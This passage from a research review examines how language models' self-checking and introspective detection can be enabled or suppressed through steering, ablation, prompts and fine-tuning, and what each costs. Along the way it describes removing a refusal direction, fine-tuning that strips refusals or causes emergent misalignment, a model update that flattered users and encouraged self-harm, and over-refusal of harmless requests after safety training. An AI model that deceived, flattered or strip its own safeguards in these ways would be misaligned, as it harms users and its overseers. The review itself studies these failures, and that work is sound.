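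The pushes being compared should also be equal in size. Birardi and Paulo turned features down with a multiplier of −2 and up with a multiplier of 20, so their experiment can't show how equal pushes would compare. Adding and subtracting the same vector at equal strength solves this problem if the vector works as intended. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard steering vector moved 30% to 50% of inputs the wrong way. A small average effect can then hide large effects in opposite directions, as in the drug trials, and a researcher might conclude that the behaviour is hard to induce when the problem is the vector.

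Checking coherence matters most when steering is strong. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles. As they increased the steering strength, the behaviours generally became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. A search for the most effective strength will therefore favour suppression unless it counts incoherent replies as failures.

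Milder side effects also matter. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods and found that stronger effects on the target generally came with more damage to other abilities. So comparing suppression and induction at the same level of side effects would be more informative than comparing the best result for each.

A fair test for self-checking would start with problems on which the unsteered model corrects about half of the errors it is able to correct. It would add and subtract the same vector at several strengths, do the same with several random vectors of equal length, and count only coherent replies. It would also include problems that the model first answers correctly, to show whether steering changes how well the model tells errors from correct answers or only how readily it revises. Repeating the test on an unrelated habit, such as writing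 bulleted lists, would show whether self-checking is easier to suppress than other behaviours.

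## Prompts and small edits that switch on self-checking a model already has

Someone who wants a model to check its work would normally try a prompt before steering. One word can be enough to prompt a check when the errors are planted. Tsui placed errors in models' own replies, as in the 1 + 1 = 3 example, and added "Wait" before letting the models continue. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

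| Problems | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple tasks | about 50% | 96% |
| School maths | about 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | about 20% | 50% |

These gains required no training and no knowledge of the models' internals. The models could evidently correct many of the errors but did not recheck them. On harder maths, half of the errors remained even with "Wait", because rechecking doesn't help a model that can't find the mistake.

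Every reply in this test contained an error, so the test could not show whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon right answers. On ordinary maths problems, "Wait" barely helped one of Zhu and colleagues' two models and made the other worse.

### Recovering from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models simple questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every word of the reply towards an unrelated feature. The steering caused errors and stayed on while the models tried to recover. The researchers set its strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each one.

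In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that scored 75. The steering was still on, and the new explanation included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and the last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of those. The four smaller models restarted at most 1.2% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies.

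The researchers then tried to make restarts more and less frequent. To increase restarts, they added one sentence to the question, telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. To reduce them, they set 26 features to zero. They had found these features by pairing replies with the wrong questions and looking for differences in activity.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Replies with a restart | Replies that improved | Share of restarts that improved the reply |
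|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| With the instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 chosen features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The instruction raised the restart rate by 24 percentage points, while ablating the chosen features lowered it by two. Restarts were rare to begin with, so the rate could rise much further than it could fall. Each effect was 26% of the largest change possible in its direction. The instruction multiplied the odds of a restart by 5.8 and the ablation divided them by 1.4, so suppression doesn't look easier by any of these measures.

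But adding a sentence and ablating features are very different interventions, and the ablation may have been weak because it missed important features. About half of the 26 ablated features were no more active when the reply was off topic than when it was on topic. On 20 new questions, ablating all 26 lowered the share of improved replies from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from roughly 12 replies to 9, which is too few to confirm the effect.

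The opposite instruction would tell the model never to restart, and it might well stop nearly all restarts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that prompts could suppress restarts but did not test any such prompt. Their experiment therefore shows that restarts are easy to enable but leaves open how hard they are to disable.

### More restarts, but not better ones

About half of the restarts improved the reply in every condition. In 1,000 replies, the instruction raised the number of successful restarts from 38 to 148 and the number of unsuccessful ones from 36 to 169. This is worthwhile when first attempts average 26 out of 100, because a failed restart can't make the reply much worse, but it could be harmful for a model that is usually right. The control runs without steering did not include the instruction, so they don't show how often it would make an unsteered model abandon a good reply.

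A success rate of one half is also not impressive, because a restart that produced another attempt of the same typical quality would score higher nearly half the time. With slightly weaker steering, the success rate reached 83%, but that figure comes from only about six restarts.

Runs without steering give better evidence that restarts help. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B the opening of an off-topic reply and let it continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the reply. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. So the model can restart after reading off-topic text in its reply, without detecting the steering itself. The instruction may have failed to raise the success rate because, although it prompted the model to stop, the steering kept disrupting the next attempt.

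Restarting seems to help the model stay on topic afterwards. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic passage the researchers supplied, and 54.5 after one of the model's own restarts. The comparison is probably biased towards the model's own restarts, because the researchers took them from replies that had already improved.

Training produced the same pattern as the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples that wander off topic, admit it and start again. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not change. They tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training, so a different recipe might do better.

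### Noticing an injected concept

A model that restarts can read its own off-topic text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) removed this clue by asking models about a disturbance before they had written anything. Lindsey computed a vector for a concept such as bread by subtracting a model's average activation for other words from its activation for "Tell me about bread". Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one.

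To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In some failures, the model seems to have registered the concept but denied it. In one case, after an injection of the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". But the vector may only have made the model more likely to mention the ocean, which would require no monitoring.

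Reporting an injected concept is only the detection stage of self-checking, and an injected concept is unlike any ordinary mistake. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to catching an ordinary mistake. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Adding one vector disabled the check, much as steering made the Countdown model accept wrong answers.

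### Removing a brake

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) repeated the injection experiment on Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts and found two small edits that made the model report far more injections.

Researchers suspected that training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. To test this, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and removed it from the activations. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Removing a random direction brought no comparable benefit. The gain was smaller in four other models and, on average, negligible in one of them.

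The refusal direction therefore inhibited detection. The researchers found it with a standard calculation, but they also ran 500 trials to decide how strongly to remove it at each layer.

The other edit added a single trained vector to the activations at one layer. The vector was trained on 8,000 examples that showed the right answer with and without an injection. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms.

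### Why zero false alarms are hard to interpret

Removing the refusal direction may have made Gemma better at telling injections from normal activity, or only more willing to report them. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often Gemma raised false alarms beforehand, and the measured rate was zero. Sensitivity, measured as d′, has no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero. The true rate is probably not exactly zero, and even a rate of 3% would produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

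The table works out d′ for two assumed rates.

| Gemma3-27B | Detection | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, assuming 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 |
| Before, assuming 10 false alarms in 1,000 | 10.8% | 1% | 1.09 |
| After removing the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 |

If we assume a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the edit mostly loosened the criterion and hardly changed sensitivity. If we assume 10 in 1,000, sensitivity rose by two-thirds. A small set of control trials would show roughly 0% false alarms at either rate.

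The trained vector raises the same problem, but a looser criterion is a less plausible explanation for its effect. Suppose detection rose from 12.5% to 87.5% and the true false-alarm rate afterwards was 1%. If a looser criterion alone caused the rise, the false-alarm rate beforehand would have been about two in a million. It seems more likely that the model's reports became more sensitive. The model need not have learned to detect anything new, though. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly made it more assertive about disturbances it could already register.

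Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by recording the probability of "yes" on every trial instead of counting answers. They could then compute the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes".

### A circuit whose default answer is no

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma produces its answer. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features each respond weakly to disturbances in a particular direction. Together they suppress a much smaller set of "gate" features in later layers. These gates push the model towards answering no, and they stay active when nothing has disturbed the activations. A disturbance that suppresses them enough allows the model to answer yes.

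During an injection, the researchers reset up to 200 gate features to the values they would have had without it, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection, and the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The two effects are similar in size, but the added reports were all false, so setting the gates changed how often the model reported an injection without making its reports more accurate.

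The researchers had to reset about 441,000 of the earlier features to get a comparable fall in detection, from 38.6% to 13.8%. The circuit therefore combines two of the structures discussed under theory. Many redundant detectors feed a small brake, and only the brake is easy to disrupt.

The gates kept working after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so refusal seems to hold detection back by a different route.

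### What preference training contributes

Models without the brake perform worse, so it is not simply an obstacle. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one, and its gates responded much less to injections. Similarly, none of the Claude models Lindsey tested at this early stage of training could distinguish injected trials from normal ones.

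To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved at successive stages of training. It first appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, had only taught the model to imitate good replies. They then continued training the model from that earlier stage with 5,000 pairs, using the pairs in different ways.

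| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 |
| Preference training with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

The pairs came from a general-purpose collection covering subjects such as code, maths and science. Leaving out any one subject didn't remove the effect, and training on any one alone produced at least some of it. The effect depended on the contrast between better and worse replies, but Macar and colleagues don't know why it leads to detection.

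Training after the text-prediction stage thus seems to give a model both the ability to tell disturbed activations from normal ones and a habit of denying the disturbance. Undoing the habit takes little work only because the training has already built the ability. In a model without this training, undoing the habit would reveal little or no such ability. Reflection is different, since Zhu and colleagues could sometimes bring it out in a model without reasoning training.

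### Context can help or hurt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used text alone to get Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to detect an injected concept. They injected the concept's vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. The earlier messages were fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from anything it had written.

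With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. These figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8% when the researchers added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and summarised Lindsey's findings. If we treat the probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.13 to 2.15. This is a clear gain in sensitivity, unlike the result for the refusal direction, because both false-alarm rates are above zero.

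The model already had information about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final word-scoring step to its intermediate layers, which shows what the model would answer if processing stopped there. Signs of the injection emerged around layer 48 of 64, were strongest around layers 58 to 62, and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers.

But the document's effect depends on the model. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, it raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 55% to 88.6% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%. The same text can therefore enable detection in one model and disable it in another with the same effort. Its content may not matter much. When the researchers asked the original Qwen model whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injections, accuracy was highest, at 84%, with meaningless filler text in place of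 the document.

That question may also be easier than it looks, because a model could find an injected concept salient without recognising that anyone had interfered. The question about injections may not isolate self-monitoring either. Injections changed the answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite work by Singh and others in which models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to their input text.

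### Equal numbers of heads in both directions

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of disabling and enabling detection. The researchers showed three models a list of ten words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked which word the injection had affected. The models could answer with a position or "none", and only the first word of the reply was scored. For concepts preselected because they worked well, the models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

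Zou and colleagues then searched for 32 attention heads that could suppress reports of an injection and 32 that could produce them. To suppress reports, they replaced the heads' outputs with what they would have been without an injection. To produce reports, they copied the heads' outputs from an injected run into an undisturbed one. In each model, the two sets shared at least 16 heads.

Qwen3-4B, for example, reported a position in 62.3% of injected runs and 10.6% of undisturbed ones, a gap of 51.7 points. Suppression lowered the rate in injected runs to 18.5%, closing 85% of the gap, while induction raised the rate in undisturbed runs to 41.8%, closing 60%.

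| Model | Share of the gap closed by suppressing reports | Share closed by producing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89% | 79% |

Suppression was more effective in all three models, and headroom can't explain the difference because both interventions had the same gap to close. This modestly supports the claim that disabling is easier. But part of the difference may come from the search for heads that produce reports. During the search, the researchers fixed the attention of a few later heads that select the position, but they did not fix it in the final test. Using more than 32 heads also produced more reports in Qwen3-4B.

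As with Gemma's gates, the reports that this intervention produced were false, because nothing had disturbed those runs.

### When a cheap switch is likely to exist

Prompts and small edits work best when a model can already check itself but something suppresses the ability. The instruction that quadrupled Llama-3.3-70B's restarts had less effect on smaller models, which rarely restarted without it. Anyone choosing between a prompt and training would therefore want to know whether the model already has the ability.

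One way to test whether a model detects more than it reports is to write the start of its report for it. Macar and colleagues began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, then let it name the concept. Gemma named the right concept in 57.7% of trials, although it had reported an injection in only 39.5% when free to answer. This suggests that Gemma had information it wasn't using, but it doesn't prove that a check was suppressed, since injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely even without self-checking.

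For ordinary mistakes, a researcher could similarly tell a model that its answer contains an error and see whether it then finds the right answer. If it usually does, a prompt or a small edit might be enough to make it correct such errors without being told about them. The researcher could also tell the model that its right answers contain errors and count how many it abandons. If it abandons right answers as readily as it corrects wrong ones, the prompt has only made it revise more.

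## Training self-checking into a model, and losing it in later training

Training a model to check itself costs money, and later training for another purpose can weaken its ability to do so.

### When asking for corrections made answers worse

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) recounts that in 2023, models often failed to correct their reasoning unless an external source told them which answers were wrong, and that asking them to try could lower their scores. Self-Refine, a well-known method from that year, had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own output. It improved dialogue replies and acronym generation, but *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) lists its gains on maths as 0 to 0.2 percentage points for three OpenAI models.

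Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, could correct its own answers to a set of maths problems. It solved 52.6% of them at the first attempt. They then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. Accuracy fell to 41.4%, because the model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

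### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried this with two sets of examples. One contained only cases in which the model had corrected its own wrong answer. The other paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows results for their own method, SCoRe. All figures are shares of all problems.

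| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
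| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every first answer in the set of successful corrections is wrong, so a model can fit these examples by always revising, without learning when a revision is necessary. After training on them, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before.

Adding examples in which both answers are right removes that shortcut but creates another, because the model can do well by giving its best first answer and then repeating it. With the paired answers, the model no longer changed any wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

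The examples also go out of date, because they contain mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

Later attempts at imitation had similar trouble. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 maths problems, varying the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. Models trained on more corrections were no more likely to fix a wrong answer. In *Project Aletheia* (2026), a small model learned from 496 verified solutions that included backtracking, but it backtracked in only 5% of cases.

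### Rewarding the correction itself

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The attempts come from the current version of the model, so it trains on mistakes it still makes.

That alone does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a right second answer, both answers improved together and the gap between them did not grow. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

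r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁).

The model earns 11 points for correcting a wrong answer and 1 for keeping a right one, and it loses 10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It gains nothing by deliberately getting the first answer wrong, because the reward for that answer depends only on whether it is right.

After this training, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The model also gave fewer wrong answers on its first attempt, and the share of them it corrected rose from just under 10% to 14.5%. If it had only become more reluctant to revise, it would have corrected fewer wrong answers, so it must have become better at knowing when to revise, at finding the right answer, or both.

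### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final answer and let the model work out how to reach it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program checked their answers and format. Each solution's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and all have the correct format, each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every word of the right solutions more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

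DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. This took 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. This training included no examples of reflection, yet the model began to re-examine its steps, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. Better first attempts could account for much of the rise in accuracy, so it doesn't measure self-checking.

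The training used 512 processors for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours. Producing the finished R1 took another 80 hours on the same number of processors, plus 5,000 processor-hours to prepare data. At $2 per processor-hour, the total cost is about $294,000. The base model had already taken 2.788 million processor-hours, according to a passage quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). At the same price, the base model cost $5.6 million, or 19 times as much.

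More recent runs have cost more. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. The training also covered office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, so we can't tell how much of the money went on self-checking.

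Reinforcement learning also takes much more computing than other kinds of training in smaller projects. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used 1,697 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and 327 for its other training stages combined. *R2-Write* (2026) gives a closer estimate of what reflection itself costs, because it trained models to reflect on and revise their writing. Imitation took 40 processor-hours, reinforcement learning took 580, and preparing the data cost $133, for a total of under $1,400 at $2 per processor-hour.

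### How much of this training builds something new

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do, the bills above overstate the cost of enabling self-checking. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with four versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, a trained version and its original ranked a different next word, or part of a word, first at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained version's top choice was nearly always among the original's five most likely.

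When the researchers replaced the original model's choice at each of these positions with the trained model's, its accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. That result is almost guaranteed, because replacing one model's choices wherever they differ from another's reproduces the other's text. Their cheaper training method is better evidence. They had each model write 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, kept 50 problems that it solved only some of the time, and trained mainly on the points where its continuation had been uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cost $5 and raised the average score on six maths tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two reinforcement learning runs on the same model, which they priced at $600 and $6,300, had reached 41.0% and 48.5%.

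The method needs problems that the model can sometimes solve, so it draws out an ability more than it builds one. The scores measure maths rather than self-checking, but Tsui found something similar for planted errors. Adding "Wait" raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, from 56.7% to 90.2%. A version of R1 scored 90.8% without the added word. On this one test, adding the word helped almost as much as reasoning training, because the expensive base model could already correct the errors.

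### Losing reasoning through unrelated training

Developers and customers often train a finished model further, which is called fine-tuning, to suit it to a particular job. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested whether a model's reasoning survives this. Sheikh first trained three copies of a model with 9 billion weights on its own correct maths solutions:

- The drilled copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
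- The once-trained copy saw 4,480 solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution copy saw the drilled copy's problems equally often, but with a different solution each time.

All three solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained each of them on 640 everyday instructions unrelated to maths, in 20 updates at three times the earlier learning rate. The drilled copy fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, while the others lost nothing. At the earlier rate, the drilled copy fell to 86.0% after a full pass through 8,544 instructions. The size of the loss is hard to predict, since in repeats of the 20-update training the drilled copy lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one.

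These figures come from tests in which Sheikh opened the reasoning section for the model. When the copies answered without this help after the harsher training, none of those Sheikh checked opened the section, whether or not they had been drilled. So 640 examples were enough to stop the models from writing out their reasoning, which is where they would have reflected.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found the same loss with data that a customer might use. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions with ordinary explained answers. Two of the models stopped writing complete reasoning on chemistry questions entirely, yet their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A customer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss. The damage sometimes spread to other subjects. On school maths, one of these models wrote complete reasoning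 for only 60% of problems. It answered 98% of those problems correctly, compared with 80% of all the problems.

Later training can also worsen calibration. Across six models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), training to follow instructions raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of training examples can change calibration considerably. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths substantially weakened two models' refusal of harmful requests, though less than training on harmful data did. People can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

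### Repairing the loss with a little data

Sheikh's drilled copy retained its ability to reason. Five updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap between it and the once-trained copy. Those updates might have taught it some maths, so Sheikh also tried examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no maths. Twenty updates on those also closed 98% of the gap. Prompting the model with "Wait" when it stopped too early closed only 41%.

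The best-known repair is for a different kind of damage, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

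To repair the model, the researchers fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its replies were still misaligned, which the researchers describe as a single ambiguous case. (They give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 times four is 140.) Fine-tuning on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of replies misaligned. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

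Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment. The repair may be so easy partly because the training amplifies tendencies the model already had. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four models. Steering in one direction caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction returned misaligned models almost to normal.

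*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports restoring lost refusal with a single example of a safe reply, and examples written by different models worked about equally well. But a higher refusal rate may only mean that the model refuses more readily, even when a request is harmless. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training made a model with 8 billion weights much harder to trick into harmful replies, but the share of ordinary harmless requests it refused rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Training to restore self-checking could similarly make a model flag its right answers as doubtful.

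Preventing the loss also takes little effort. Sheikh replaced 6.25% of the later training data with the original maths solutions, and the drilled copy kept 91.5% accuracy instead of falling to 59.3%. Twist and colleagues left the empty reasoning section out of what the model learned to imitate. This preserved much more of the reasoning in three of their four models and required no new data.

### Comparing the costs

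The next table separates the resources needed once to build an ability from those needed later to switch it on or off. A dagger marks a cell that can't be compared with the others in its column, because it either counts attempts the model generated during training or measures something other than error correction. Updates can't be compared with dollars either, because an update costs far more for a large model than for a small one.

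| Change | Case | Examples | Compute or price | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | SCoRe | 1.5 million† | 3,000 updates | Effect of a second attempt: −11.2 to +4.4 points |
| Building | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million† | about $203,000 | Competition maths: 15.6% to 77.9%† |
| Building | Larger MiMo-V2.6 model | Not reported | $2.6 million | Programming tasks: 58.4 to 72.6† |
| Switching on | DeepSeek-V3 with "Wait" | None | One word | Accuracy after planted errors: 56.7% to 90.2% |
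| Switching on | Qwen2.5-7B, cheaper method | 1,000 | $5 | Six maths tests: 35.1% to 47.2%† |
| Losing | Drilled copy | 640 | 20 updates | Maths: 95.4% to 59.3%† |
| Losing | Chemistry fine-tuning | 2,674 | 3 passes | Complete reasoning on chemistry: down to 0%† |
| Losing | GPT-4o, insecure code | 6,000 | Not reported | Malicious replies to unrelated questions† |
| Repairing | Drilled copy | about 160, if batches were the same size | 5 updates | 98% of the gap in maths closed† |
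| Repairing | GPT-4o, secure code | 120 to 200 | 35 updates | Misaligned replies: down to 0.1%† |

Comparing the first rows with the losses means comparing the price of building self-checking with the price of switching it off. This makes self-checking look extremely fragile, since a few hundred examples can undo the effect of training that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Once the ability exists, though, losing it and restoring it cost about the same. The dozens of runs that Sheikh reports used about $2,400 of computing in total, so no single loss or repair can have cost much.

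In both cases where the same researchers measured a loss and its repair, the repair took fewer examples. This doesn't show that repair inherently needs less data, because neither study measured the smallest amount of data that would cause the loss. Sheikh's drilled copy fell 10 points or more below the once-trained copy after just 20 updates at the ordinary learning rate.

Restoring reasoning does require a person to know more than suppressing it. The chemistry answers suppressed reasoning without anyone intending it, but someone has to notice the loss before they can repair it, and accuracy alone may not reveal it. They also need suitable examples, although the results with health advice and format-only examples suggest that these don't have to match the damage closely.

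Repair may also be easy only for abilities that the original model already had. Sheikh taught the same 9-billion-weight model something it could hardly do, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited space. The once-trained copy's score rose from 0.2% to 66.3%. All three copies then lost the skill after the 20 harsh updates on everyday instructions, including the two that had kept their ordinary maths through those updates. Sheikh did not try to repair this loss. If the skill was erased rather than suppressed, restoring it could take as much training as teaching it did.

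## What the cost difference means for attackers and defenders

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker a model that does whatever they ask, while removing its self-checking gives them one that makes more mistakes. An attacker therefore has little reason to disable self-checking in a model they use themselves, and gains only if somebody else relies on it. Accidental damage requires no motive, so accidents may well cause most cases of lost self-checking.

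### Three levels of access

| Access | What can weaken self-checking | Whom it affects | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Wording that asks for an immediate answer | Readers of that conversation | The user, by asking again |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Training examples without reasoning | Users of that customer's version | The customer or the provider |
| Full weights | All of the above, plus steering, ablation and compression | Anyone who runs that copy | Only whoever runs the copy |

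With prompts alone, disabling a check on planted errors takes one word, the same as enabling it. The effect normally ends with the conversation, although a model that reads emails or web pages also takes in text that other people wrote.

Customers who fine-tune a model through a service can do lasting damage without noticing, as happened with the chemistry examples. But the provider still has the original weights and can test the new version before anyone uses it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that some defences require such a provider, because they change the fine-tuning itself or repair the model afterwards.

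The ablation and steering experiments all required full access to the model. A closed model's developer has that access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why problems are harder to contain once weights are public. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because people keep their copies.

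Open-weight models often pass through several developers, each of whom may modify them. One developer could weaken self-checking for everyone who receives the model afterward, and this is the clearest case in which an attacker would benefit from weakening it.

Keeping weights private only delays this, because open-weight models follow closed ones by a few months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months, both on a general index of ability and on the length of task that models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months,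 according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models or measures self-checking.

### Safeguards lost by accident

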